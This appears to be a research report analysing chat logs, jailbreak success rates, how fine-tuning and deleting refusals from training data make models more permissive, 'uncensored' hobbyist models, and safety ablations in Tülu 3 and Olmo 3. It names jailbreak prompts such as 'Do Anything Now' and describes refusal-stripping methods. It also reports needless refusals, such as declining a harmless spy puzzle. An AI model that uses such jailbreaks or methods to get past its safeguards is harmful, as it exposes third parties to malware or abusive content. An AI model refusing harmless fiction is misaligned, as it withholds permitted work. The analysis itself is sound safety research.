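Some people who want role-play use services designed for it. Character.AI, where people create characters and chat with them, has more than 20 million monthly users, according to Gupta and colleagues. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined the descriptions of characters on the site and found that most were openly intimate or hinted at intimacy. Only 5% of the descriptions of popular characters involved a non-intimate relationship, such as a family one. If people who want romantic role-play go there instead of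 to ChatGPT, ChatGPT's low figure is a poor measure of how many of them there are.

Role-play is also common among people who use open-weight models, which anyone can download. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, and reported that creative role-play and coding help were both unusually popular. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter's data, found that role-play and programming made up larger shares of the use of open-weight models than of closed ones.

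OpenRouter's customers choose their own models, so they are no more typical of the public than WildChat's visitors. OpenRouter's figures also count tokens rather than people. A chatbot normally reprocesses the earlier conversation with every new message, so one long role-play can use as many tokens as hundreds of quick questions. The data are good evidence that role-play is in heavy demand outside WildChat, but they could again reflect a fairly small number of very active people.

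## What did the logged chatbots reply, and what does a model learn from the replies?

A model trained to copy the replies in a chat log also learns to copy the refusals, so a logged request for erotica makes the model more permissive only if the logged chatbot complied.

Fine-tuning a model that has already learned to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse them less often, even when all the new examples are harmless.

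### Replies in WildChat

Zhao and colleagues report that, in WildChat's first release, OpenAI's classifier flagged 6.05% of users' messages and 5.18% of the chatbots', while Detoxify flagged 8.12% and 3.91%. If flags measured compliance, dividing the chatbots' rate by the users' would suggest that the chatbots went along with about 86% of the flagged requests using OpenAI's classifier, but 48% using Detoxify.

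Neither figure is a good estimate, because a flagged reply can follow an unflagged request. In April and May 2023, the flagged share was higher for replies than for requests. Each request gets one reply, so some flagged replies must have followed unflagged requests.

The share of replies that were flagged fell sharply after June 2023 and kept falling. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to OpenAI's June 27 update to its models. That seems right, because a change in what users wanted wouldn't easily explain why the share for replies dropped below the share for requests. What a model learns from WildChat therefore depends on which months of data its developer uses. WildLlama was trained on conversations up to July 16, 2023, and about four fifths of that period came before the update.

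Zhao and colleagues also tested seven popular "jailbreaks", prompts meant to get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions. They counted an attempt as successful if either classifier flagged the reply. The "Narotica" prompt succeeded 62% of the time and "JailMommy" 71%, but "Do Anything Now" only 16%. Across all 9,845 attempts, the seven prompts succeeded about 52% of the time. "Do Anything Now" doesn't specifically request erotica, so a chatbot could probably comply with it without writing anything a classifier would flag.

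### Replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M

Zheng and colleagues give separate counts for seven of the models in their log. The ratio in this table is the number of conversations with a flagged reply divided by the number with a flagged request. The last column comes from a separate test of several models on the same 50 jailbreak prompts.

| Model | Conversations | With a flagged request | With a flagged reply | Ratio | Flagged in the 50-prompt test |
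|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 | 6,721 | 94.9% | not reported |
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 | 13,463 | 84.5% | 66% (version 1.5) |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 3,043 | 2,112 | 69.4% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7,578 | 175 | 94 | 53.7% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 | 109 | 29.6% | 34% |
| Claude-2 | 2,241 | 78 | 18 | 23.1% | 18% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 | 53 | 6.4% | 16% |

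The ratios can't be read directly as compliance rates, because Zheng and colleagues define the two counts separately and don't say that a flagged reply counts only if the conversation also has a flagged request. If flagged replies count without one, the ratios overstate how often flagged requests drew flagged replies.

The models also had different users. About 23% of Vicuna-33B's conversations contain a flagged request, compared with 3% of Vicuna-13B's. Vicuna-13B was part of the site's default model family, while people may have sought out Vicuna-33B because it wrote good erotica. The counts also include duplicates, so one person who sent the same scene a thousand times could noticeably change a model's ratio.

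The 50-prompt test removes these differences, and the gaps between models shrink. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have the same rate of flagged replies. Llama-2's rate rises from 6% to 16%, perhaps because the test uses the top five jailbreak attempts from each of ten models, which are harder to resist than ordinary requests. A single reply changes a model's rate by two percentage points, so small gaps mean little. But Vicuna and Alpaca, which had no safety training, still produced flagged replies about twice as often as the OpenAI models and about four times as often as Claude-2 and Llama-2.

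Even this test measures how often replies are flagged, not how often chatbots comply. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran moderation classifiers on 100 answers that they had checked by hand and found harmful. OpenAI's classifier flagged 21 of them. Detoxify, with a much higher cut-off than the WildChat team used, flagged 27. A chatbot could therefore explain how to commit fraud, and these classifiers would usually not flag the answer.

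The classifiers probably do better on erotica, which makes up most of what they flagged here. Of the conversations with flagged replies, 81% for Vicuna-13B and 93% for Vicuna-33B had a sexual flag. The ratios for these two models therefore mostly measure willingness to write sexual content, and we can learn little from them about requests for malware, for example.

A reply can also comply with an unsafe request without being harmful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) used one program to check whether models complied with unsafe requests and another to check whether the replies were harmful. Compliance was generally more common than harm, because the models gave some safe answers that weren't refusals.

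Despite these problems, the differences matter to anyone choosing which conversations to train a model on. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 on replies from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and another on replies from open models. The two sets probably contained very different examples of how to handle explicit requests, but the team didn't test either copy for refusals.

### What happens when a developer deletes refusals

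Suppose that a log holds 100 disallowed requests, and that the chatbot answered 30 and refused 70. Suppose also that the new model can't tell the two groups apart, so it answers all such requests with the same probability *p*. Ignoring the wording of the replies, its training loss is

$$L(p) = -30\log p - 70\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest at *p* = 0.3, so a model that fits the log exactly complies 30% of the time. Now delete 60 of the refusals, as some hobbyist developers did with refusals in ShareGPT. The log then has 30 answers and 10 refusals, and the best fit becomes

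$$\frac{30}{30+10} = 75\%$$

The share of disallowed requests in the log has fallen, the requests are no worse than before, and nobody has added harmful text. If the developer had instead deleted 20 of the 30 answers, the model would comply 12.5% of the time (10 out of 80).

The change can be even larger when the models are used. Chatbots normally choose each token at random according to its probability, but a developer can make them always choose the most likely one. In this simple case, the first model would then refuse every disallowed request, and the second would answer all of them.

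Real models can partly tell requests apart. If the logged chatbot answered mild requests and refused extreme ones, the new model can learn roughly which requests to refuse. Deleting the refusals removes most of the examples of extreme requests, and the model may then treat those requests like mild ones. The "Narotica" prompt is closer to the simple case, because nearly the same text recurs thousands of times with different outcomes.

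### Losing refusals by training on harmless data

Qi and colleagues are usually cited for the finding that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. They took two models that already refused most harmful requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, and fine-tuned each for one pass through Alpaca or Dolly, two ordinary collections of instructions and answers. (The Alpaca chatbot in the table above is named after the same project.) They gave the models 330 harmful instructions, covering 11 categories that OpenAI's or Meta's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. This table gives the share of replies that scored 5.

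| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

When Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation classifier on these two collections, it flagged at most 0.04% of the users' or chatbots' messages in either one. A developer who removed every flagged message from a chat log could therefore still train a more permissive model on the rest.

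Training on harmful replies does far more damage per example. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of reply 91.8% of the time, and Llama-2 80.0% of the time. The test instructions didn't overlap with the training examples, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general.

Training on ten conversations with no harmful content raised the rate almost as much. In these conversations, the model took on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and carried out innocent tasks. The rate reached 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama-2. But the test used the same obedient persona, so these results don't show how the models would behave without it.

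Newer models show the same effect. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, and its rate of harmful replies rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

Those figures come from harsh training. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gets 25%, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. With 5,000 examples it fell to 28.0%, so the training had damaged much more than the refusals. The results with LoRA, a gentler method that trains a small set of added weights without changing the original ones, are more informative. Llama's rate of harmful replies rose from 2.4% with 100 examples to 44.8% with 5,000, while its MMLU score was still 65.3%, so it had lost many of its refusals but kept most of its knowledge. Qwen's rate of harmful replies reached only 9.1% with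 the same training.

Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning overrides a model's tendency to refuse rather than erasing it. In the model's internal activity, they found that the signal for refusing was still there but the signal for complying had become stronger. After fine-tuning on 100 examples had damaged the model, training it on only ten examples of refusing harmful requests brought the rate of harmful replies back to zero. Ten examples would probably not be enough if the model had to learn from scratch what to refuse. The team then tested the repaired models on knowledge and reading, but those tests don't measure whether the models had also started to refuse harmless requests.

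Some chat logs could be less damaging than Alpaca because they contain refusals. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 refusal examples into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful rate was 19.7% instead of 31.8%. With 1,000 examples, the rate was 22.1%, so adding more didn't help further.

### How large is the effect?

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) blame much of the damage on poor training settings. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, it gave unsafe replies to 16% of adversarial prompts. They reduced this to about 5% by adjusting settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, and the model remained about as useful. Fine-tuning on a third collection, ORCA, raised the rate to no more than 0.19% even before these adjustments. The highest learning rate they tried on this model did the most harm, and Guo and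 colleagues used that same rate for full fine-tuning.

The choice of data can matter even more. In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with LoRA on twelve datasets they considered harmless, then gave each resulting model 520 harmful requests. The original model gave harmful replies to 0.2% of them. That rate rose to 85.6% after training on OpenHermes, a general instruction dataset, and to 64.0% after Dolly, but only to 1.7% after competition mathematics and 0.8% after AG News, a collection of news articles. Open chat logs are much more like OpenHermes and Dolly than like maths problems, so we might expect them to raise the rate considerably too. However, Alpaca is also a general dataset, and it raised the rate to only 9.6%.

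Some of the reported harm may be measurement error. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions, some of the models answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the classifier judged many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Aliev and colleagues also used multiple-choice collections, so some of their figures for those collections could have the same error, but their figures for OpenHermes and Dolly shouldn't.

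Fine-tuning can even make a model safer. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen-3-4B on school mathematics, its rate of harmful replies fell from 27% to 8%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the same problems, the rate rose on one set of harmful requests and fell on another. There is good evidence that harmless data can weaken refusals, but the effect varies so much that a developer has to measure it for each model and log.

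### Starting from a base model

A base model has no safety training to lose, so this second effect matters much less. WildLlama started from the base version of Llama 2, as did the two copies that Zheng and colleagues trained. Anything these models learned about refusing during fine-tuning came from the logged replies.

However, base models also refuse some requests. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that they refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for chat models, and that both refused 3% of harmless ones. Newer base models may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT replies that people posted online. The same analysis found signs that chat training added new refusal mechanisms to the first version of LLaMA, whose training data predates ChatGPT. If a developer removes every disallowed request from a log, a model trained on the rest has to rely on the refusal behavior its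 base model already had.

When a developer fine-tunes an existing chat model on a chat log, the model may become more permissive because it learns from explicit or harmful replies, because it loses some of its earlier safety training, or both. To separate these effects, the developer could fine-tune two copies of the model with the same settings, one on a sample of the whole log and the other on an equally large sample of its harmless conversations. Any drop in refusals in the second copy would come from the loss of safety training, and the difference between the copies would show the added effect of the disallowed requests and their replies.

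## Why did hobbyist developers strip refusals from ShareGPT data, and what did they get?

Hobbyists deleted refusals from ShareGPT because they liked Vicuna's answers but not the lectures it had learned from ChatGPT. The community called the models they trained on the remaining data "uncensored", meaning that they seldom refused. ShareGPT contained almost no sexual content, so these models were willing to write it mainly because the hobbyists had removed the refusals.

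### From Vicuna to "unfiltered" Vicuna

When LMSYS announced Vicuna on March 30, 2023, it released the model and the training code but not the ShareGPT conversations used to train it. The team had filtered out some inappropriate or low-quality conversations, but many of ChatGPT's refusals remained. Anyone with another copy of the conversations could repeat the training, which cost about $140 for the 7-billion-parameter version.

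The developer anon8231489123 posted a copy of the ShareGPT data on Hugging Face without the refusals and moralizing replies. In anon8231489123's thread *Which dataset?*, another developer describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on this copy on April 3, four days after Vicuna's announcement. In the thread *sharegpt dataset*, winglian asked the Vicuna team to release a version of Vicuna trained on the same data. Another user pointed to vicuna-13b-free, which the developer reeducator had already made, and the team closed the thread.

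Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, did the same for WizardLM, a model trained on ChatGPT's answers to a set of instructions rather than on a chat log. In an example from that data in Hartford's *Uncensored Models*, the prompt asks the chatbot to imagine being a spy and hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotes about success, and the chatbot declines to assist with espionage. Such refusals understandably annoyed people who wanted help with fiction. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz later gave Hartford a grant of undisclosed size, according to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI*.

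The name "unfiltered" is misleading, because these developers filtered the data more heavily than LMSYS had. Some also wanted to remove political content. In *V4.3 Early Testing*, a discussion of vicuna-13b-free, one developer described removing role-plays from another dataset because they had a time traveler urging humanity to get diversity and equitable housing right. A second participant proposed removing religious material, and a third objected that a general model should be able to answer factual questions about religion. A reader of Hartford's essay asked how anyone could identify "biased" answers without adding a bias of their own. The question is fair, because deleting the answers that hobbyists disliked doesn't make the rest neutral.

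### What the deletions changed

In the copy of ShareGPT that Zhao and colleagues examined, OpenAI's classifier flagged 0.28% of the chatbot's messages, counting every category of toxicity. The copy has 94,145 conversations with an average of 3.51 exchanges each, so the number of flagged replies is roughly

$$94{,}145 \times 3.51 \times 0.0028 \approx 925$$

The classifier misses many toxic replies, but even if it missed half of them, less than 0.6% of ShareGPT replies would be toxic, and only some of those would be sexual. The flagged share of replies is about 18 times as high in WildChat. The hobbyists used other copies of ShareGPT, so their exact numbers will differ.

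A model trained on this data therefore had very few explicit scenes to imitate. Its base model, LLaMA, could presumably write them already. Deleting the refusals left mostly examples of compliance. WizardLM supports this explanation, since Hartford used no chat logs and still found the new model "much more compliant".

There is little evidence on how much more compliant these models were. Hartford's essay describes a single test, a request for obscene insults, and doesn't print the model's answer. Neither the essay nor the notes published with the models give refusal rates before and after the deletions. Standard Vicuna already complied with many sexual requests, so the change may have been smaller than the word "uncensored" implies.

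In *vicuna-13b-free*, reeducator reports training the model with a general instruction not to decline sensitive topics, and recommends that users include the instruction too. Some of the model's compliance could therefore come from that instruction as well as from the deletions.

### Why some refusals survived

reeducator also warned that "censorship" might still appear in the model's output. A user of the earlier 7-billion-parameter model complained that it kept advising against things and refusing to condone them, even though the developers thought they had removed all such replies. They came up with several explanations.

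One explanation was that the model had picked up the habit from users' messages. This seems unlikely, because Vicuna's training code doesn't teach the model to reproduce those messages.

Another explanation was that the refusals came from LLaMA itself. *Base LLMs refuse too* later found that the first LLaMA refused about half of a set of harmful requests before any chat training. But its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralistic. The base model might therefore explain why Vicuna refused some requests, but not the moralizing that the hobbyists were complaining about.

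The developers also suspected that the standard introduction Vicuna's code puts before every conversation, which describes the chatbot as an AI assistant, contributed to refusals. A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* found some evidence for this. Pythia, another base model, refused 13% of harmful requests without the introduction and all of them with it, although many of the replies with the introduction just claimed not to understand or not to be able to help.

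The simplest explanation is that the developers missed some refusals. One of them said the moralizing language was nowhere in the data, but a further search found 138 matches for such phrases. Even that few, among hundreds of thousands of replies, could have mattered. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with only ten examples, although their model, unlike LLaMA, had already been through safety training.

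The remaining refusals appeared mostly when someone asked a question with no earlier conversation. They were rare once the model had more context, so people who used it for role-play, which usually starts with a character description, probably saw few of them.

### Adding role-play data

Some of the same developers wanted to add role-play as well as remove refusals. They considered Bluemoon RP, a collection of role-play conversations, and SuperHOT, which the developer kaiokendev was building from the same logs. SuperHOT would add descriptions of the characters and settings, along with messages that adjust a role-play partway through.

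Supporters hoped that training on darker stories would make the model a better storyteller and weaken its "positivity bias", a wholesome tone that they blamed on ChatGPT. kaiokendev doubted that a general model needed such data and thought it would probably make the model worse at following instructions. The developers planned two models, one trained on ShareGPT alone and one trained on both ShareGPT and Bluemoon.

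Adding role-play data makes a model more permissive in a different way from deleting refusals, because the new data can contain material that ShareGPT lacked. If a developer does both at once, nobody can tell which change made the model more permissive. One participant distinguished between a model that writes offensive material when asked and one that produces it unprompted. In this participant's view, the project aimed only to stop the refusals.

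### Who wants sexual role-play?

Recent research on Character.AI shows that plenty of people want sexual role-play from chatbots. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* examined 2,078 Reddit posts, including many complaints about how the service handles sexual content. Far more complaints were that the characters were not sexual enough than that they were too sexual, although the paper gives no counts. The company had tightened its filters, presumably because many of its users were minors. One person wrote that even cuddling and kissing now triggered the filter, and others said that replies stopped partway through a scene.

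A smaller group had the opposite problem. One person's character proposed marriage after a single compliment, and others were disturbed when characters flirted during role-play about parents and children.

People annoyed by a filter have more reason to post on Reddit than people who are content with it, so we can't infer from their complaints what most users want. But the complaints show a market for less restricted models. The researchers warn that tighter limits could push people towards less regulated services.

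General-purpose assistants have varied widely in what they allow. In April and May 2025, Lai gave four of them 20 role-play requests, ranging from a romantic sunset to graphic sex (*Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?*, 2025).

| Model | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Refused all 20, including the merely romantic ones |
| GPT-4o | Wrote romantic scenes and steered away from explicit ones |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Wrote romantic and suggestive scenes, gave mixed responses to explicit requests, and refused the most graphic |
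| DeepSeek-V3 | Inconsistent, sometimes promising to stay respectful and then writing a sexual scene |

On a scale from 0 (a complete refusal) to 4 (a description of sexual activity), Claude scored 0 on one mildly suggestive request, GPT-4o scored 1, and Gemini and DeepSeek both scored 4. The test had only five requests at each level of explicitness, too few to give reliable rates. It also measured the models' behavior rather than their developers' written policies, and newer models may behave differently. Still, a romance novelist in 2025 could reasonably have found these differences arbitrary and preferred a model without such limits.

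### How common are uncensored models now?

Three studies have tried to count the uncensored models on Hugging Face. One of them, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), found 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023, when hobbyists began training on the unfiltered data, to 872 in March 2025. Hartford's WizardLM-13B-Uncensored was the tenth most liked.

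*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories (pages that each normally hold one model) by searching for words associated with uncensored models. "Roleplay" was one of those words, so the total may include role-play models from which nobody had removed any refusals.

People often compress an uncensored model so that it runs on a home computer, then upload the compressed copy. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted these copies separately, finding 3,471 original models and 8,164 compressed copies between January 2024 and March 2026. The two earlier totals are larger than 3,471 at least partly because they include copies. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort the repositories and didn't check the results against human judgments, so these counts are approximate too.

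Most of the newest models were probably made without ShareGPT data. According to 10a Labs, a single automated tool accounted for 54% of new original models in early 2026. The tool alters a finished model directly, so its users don't need a set of conversations.

Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests, covering subjects such as fraud and disinformation. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Some of the gap may come from the choice of models, since Sokhansanj didn't compare each modified model with its own original. Erotica wasn't one of the categories, so the test provides little evidence about it.

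Sexual role-play seems to be a small part of what developers build with these models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. Only 92 (5.6%) were for sexual role-play or stories, compared with 37% for general chatbots and 16% for cybersecurity tools. This probably understates private use, because someone who chats with a character at home has no reason to publish an application. There is also commercial demand. Venice.ai, which commissioned a model from Hartford, charges $0.50 per million input tokens for its uncensored role-play model and $0.20 for its general uncensored one.

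### The case for these models and the objections

Hartford argues that people should control the software on their own computers, just as they control their toasters, cars and knives. The argument applies only to models that people run themselves, since Hartford accepts that a public chatbot should resist dangerous questions.

An obvious objection to removing refusals is that a model's output can harm other people. Hartford replies that being curious about how to build a bomb is very different from building one, and that knowledge itself isn't illegal. This is a fair defence of most curious people, but it doesn't help much with malware, where the model supplies a working tool. 10a Labs classified 25% of the applications it found as explicitly malicious, including some designed to generate malware, and the other 75% as ambiguous, with both legitimate and harmful uses. The 25% may overstate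 the problem, because the category also includes content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could cover a lot of things.

Hartford's second argument is that many chatbots refuse to help write scenes of rape, torture and murder, which appear in stories such as *Game of Thrones*. Hartford also defends erotic role-play as a legitimate and legal use, even if other people disapprove. The argument is persuasive for fiction about invented adults, and the spy puzzle shows that some refusals protect nobody.

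The argument is much less persuasive for sexual content about minors or real people. According to a summary by the First Amendment Coalition, fears about child sexual abuse material were already prominent when *The New York Times* reported on unrestricted chatbots in July 2023. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* found character descriptions that set up intimacy between a minor and an adult, and a popular character based on a real K-pop singer, with hints of romance. So some people will ask for such content even on a service with filters.

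Hartford's argument from legality doesn't justify illegal material, but deleting every refusal removes the examples that would teach a model to decline requests for it. A developer could instead delete refusals like the one in the spy puzzle and keep those that concern children. That would take more work, and the result would no longer be "uncensored", but it would address most of Hartford's complaint about fiction.

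Hartford also points out that ChatGPT's refusals reflect American popular culture and, in Hartford's view, liberal politics. Hartford argues that Christians, Muslims, Democrats and Republicans should all be able to have their own models. But deleting the refusals leaves ChatGPT's other answers in the training data, so the new model still inherits most of ChatGPT's outlook. Many refusals, such as those about making methamphetamine, also have little to do with cultural differences.

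Hartford answers that people can add their own values afterwards, as a separate layer, but need a model without built-in refusals to start from. QuixiAI gives this as the purpose of *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored*. The idea is technically reasonable, given how few examples Guo and colleagues needed to restore refusals. But nobody has to add the layer, and many of the applications that 10a Labs found use uncensored models because those models lack it.

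QuixiAI tells users that they are responsible for what the models write, as they would be for what they do with a knife, gun or car. A company that runs a chatbot can read conversations and close accounts, but WYSU (2026) reports that developers can't monitor a model that runs on somebody else's computer. They can't easily withdraw it either. One account that had posted 936 compressed models later disappeared from Hugging Face along with all of them, but 10a Labs says other people's copies remain in circulation.

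GPT-4 wrote a reply to the essay on request, and Hartford published it in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. Hartford found some validity on both sides but called the original argument "stronger and, of course, correct".

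## How permissive are research models trained on these logs?

Research models trained on open chat logs differ widely in how readily they answer harmful requests. Vicuna gave flagged answers to most prompts in a hard set. Tülu 3, which Ai2 trained partly on WildChat, refuses more harmful requests than Meta's own chat version of the same base model. The difference seems to come mostly from safety data (example requests paired with refusals or other safe replies), which Ai2 added and Vicuna's developers didn't. When Ai2 left WildChat out and kept everything else, its model became only slightly safer.

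These results mostly concern requests such as help with crime. They are much weaker evidence about how readily the same models write explicit content.

The last column of this table uses two measures. For Vicuna and Alpaca, it gives the share of 50 hard prompts that got a flagged answer, so lower is safer. For Ai2's models, it gives the finished model's safety score out of 100, so higher is safer.

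| Model | Starting model | Log data used in SFT | Who wrote the replies | Safety result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B v1.5 | Llama 2 | ShareGPT | ChatGPT | 66% flagged |
| Alpaca-13B | LLaMA | None | An older OpenAI model | 74% flagged |
| WildLlama | Llama 2 7B | WildChat up to July 2023 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | None reported |
| Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 100,000 WildChat conversations | GPT-4 | 85.5 |
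| Olmo 3 7B Think | Olmo 3 7B | 83,054 WildChat prompts | DeepSeek R1 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Olmo 3 7B Think, after SFT | 302,406 WildChat prompts | Mostly GPT-4.1 | 87.6 |

### The early models

Zheng and colleagues took the 50 hard prompts from jailbreak attempts in LMSYS-Chat-1M. ShareGPT may not be the cause of Vicuna's 66%, because Alpaca did no better without training on any chat log. Alpaca learned from 52,002 instructions written by a language model, and OpenAI's classifier flags almost none of them. So a lack of safety training is enough to make a model fail this test, even if its training data isn't explicit or harmful.

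Vicuna and Alpaca differ by only four prompts out of 50, which is too few to show that ShareGPT made Vicuna safer. Vicuna and Llama-2-13B-chat, which gave a flagged answer to 16% of prompts, differ by 25. Both started from Llama 2, so the difference must come mainly from what their developers did next. Meta gave its model safety training, while LMSYS trained Vicuna to copy ChatGPT's answers. Those answers included many refusals, but ShareGPT contains so few flagged requests that Vicuna's training data probably included few examples of resisting a jailbreak.

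The choice of prompts may also have affected the scores. If the top five attempts against each of the ten models had worked, then any of those models faced five prompts, or 10% of the test, that had already succeeded against it. This could explain much of Llama-2's 16% but little of Vicuna's 66%.

WildLlama is the simplest example of a model trained on WildChat. Zhao and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on the raw conversations for three passes, using Vicuna's code and settings. With GPT-4 as the judge, WildLlama beat Vicuna in 31% of comparisons, lost in 20%, and tied in the rest. It did particularly well at role-play and coding on MT-bench.

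The role-play result comes from only ten MT-bench questions, which ask the model to play characters such as a doctor or a hundred-year-old tree. A good score means that the model stays in character. The questions don't test whether it would write an explicit scene.

Zhao and colleagues' paper has no safety test of WildLlama, so we don't know how permissive it is. A reasonable guess from its training data is that it writes sexual content fairly readily, because most of the conversations took place before OpenAI's June 2023 update, when the chatbots' replies were more often sexual. We also don't know how permissive Zheng and colleagues' two models trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M are.

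### Removing WildChat from Tülu 3

The best evidence comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). They trained several copies of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, each with one kind of data left out (an ablation).

The full mixture has 939,344 examples, including 100,000 of WildChat's GPT-4 conversations, with the original replies, and 110,983 safety examples. The safety score is the average of six tests, which mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. Two also test whether it answers harmless ones. One of these, XSTest, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, such as questions that use violent words figuratively.

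| Training data | Average of 12 scores | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 60.1 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| Without WildChat | 58.9 | 7.5 | 95.2 |
| Without safety data | 58.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 |
| Without persona data | 58.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
| Without maths data | 58.2 | 12.0 | 93.5 |

The persona data are maths, coding and instruction-following exercises, not role-play. A language model wrote them from the viewpoints of many invented people to make them more varied.

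The model fails 6.9% of the safety tests when trained with WildChat and 4.8% without it. Leaving out the safety data instead raises the failure rate to 25.3%. The safety data therefore has almost nine times as large an effect as WildChat, although the two sets are about the same size.

Something about WildChat itself probably weakened the model's refusals a little. Removing it raised the safety score by 2.1 points, more than removing the persona data or the maths data did. Removing any data also gives the safety examples a larger share of what remains, but that share rose only from 12% to 13% without WildChat, compared with about 17% without the persona data and 18% without the maths data.

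Chance may also have contributed. Lambert and colleagues trained the full mixture five times with different random seeds, and the overall averages ranged from 59.8 to 60.1. A single score can vary more than an average of twelve scores, so a two-point change in safety could be partly luck, though an 18-point change is too large for that.

Lambert and colleagues describe the safety data as "orthogonal" to the rest, meaning it changes the safety score but has little effect on other skills. Most of the fall in the average, from 60.1 to 58.0, comes from the safety score, which is one of the twelve scores averaged. Across the other eleven, the average falls only from 57.1 to 56.5. A developer can therefore add refusals without making the model much worse at anything else.

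Without WildChat in its training data, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 falls from 12.4% to 7.5%. That is a large loss in ordinary conversation for a small gain in safety, so most developers would presumably keep the log and rely on the safety data.

Lambert and colleagues measured the effect of WildChat only in a mixture that also contained the safety data. To show what WildChat does on its own, they would also need a model trained without either. The safety data may have hidden most of the harm from WildChat, or GPT-4's refusals in WildChat may have helped the model trained without safety data reach 74.7. A hobbyist who plans to train on WildChat alone can't tell from this table what to expect.

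The Tülu 3 team also used a part of WildChat with fairly cautious replies, the conversations answered by GPT-4. These make up about a quarter of the log, and Zhao and colleagues' breakdown by model version implies that about 71% of them date from November 2023 or later, well after the update that made flagged replies less common. WildLlama was trained on conversations from the earlier period, so Tülu 3's small loss of safety may not apply to it.

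Lambert and colleagues also removed 5.4% of the GPT-4 conversations because their prompts overlapped with the safety tests. This is good practice, since a model shouldn't be tested on prompts it was trained on. But one of the tests uses "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, and WildChat contains thousands of copies of such prompts, so the team probably removed many of the dataset's jailbreaks. The ablation can't measure what a model would have learned from GPT-4's answers to those jailbreaks.

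The copy without WildChat was still trained on some WildChat prompts, because the safety data included them. These were harmful requests paired with safe replies, so they would have trained the model to refuse.

The 93.1 is somewhat inflated because two of the six tests, WildGuardTest and WildJailbreakTest, come from the same projects as most of the safety training data. The team removed overlapping prompts, but a model still does better on a test that resembles its training data. This affects the comparison with other companies' models more than the comparison between copies.

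The scores in the table are for models after SFT only. Preference training lowered Tülu 3's safety score to 87.2, and a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for solving maths problems correctly and following precise instructions, lowered it to 85.5. Resistance to "Do Anything Now" prompts fell the most, from 88.3% to 62.0%. Even so, the finished model scored about ten points higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (75.2) on the same tests.

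### Olmo 3

Ai2 also trained its later Olmo 3 models on WildChat's prompts, but mostly with new replies. The main models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) are the Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models, which answer directly.

The team trained the Instruct models on 302,406 WildChat prompts, about 14% of the supervised fine-tuning mixture. GPT-4.1 wrote new replies to replace those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For the 7-billion-parameter Think model, the team used 83,054 WildChat prompts, and DeepSeek R1 wrote both the reasoning and the replies. The team also removed WildChat conversations tagged as unsafe.

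| Model | Safety after SFT | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

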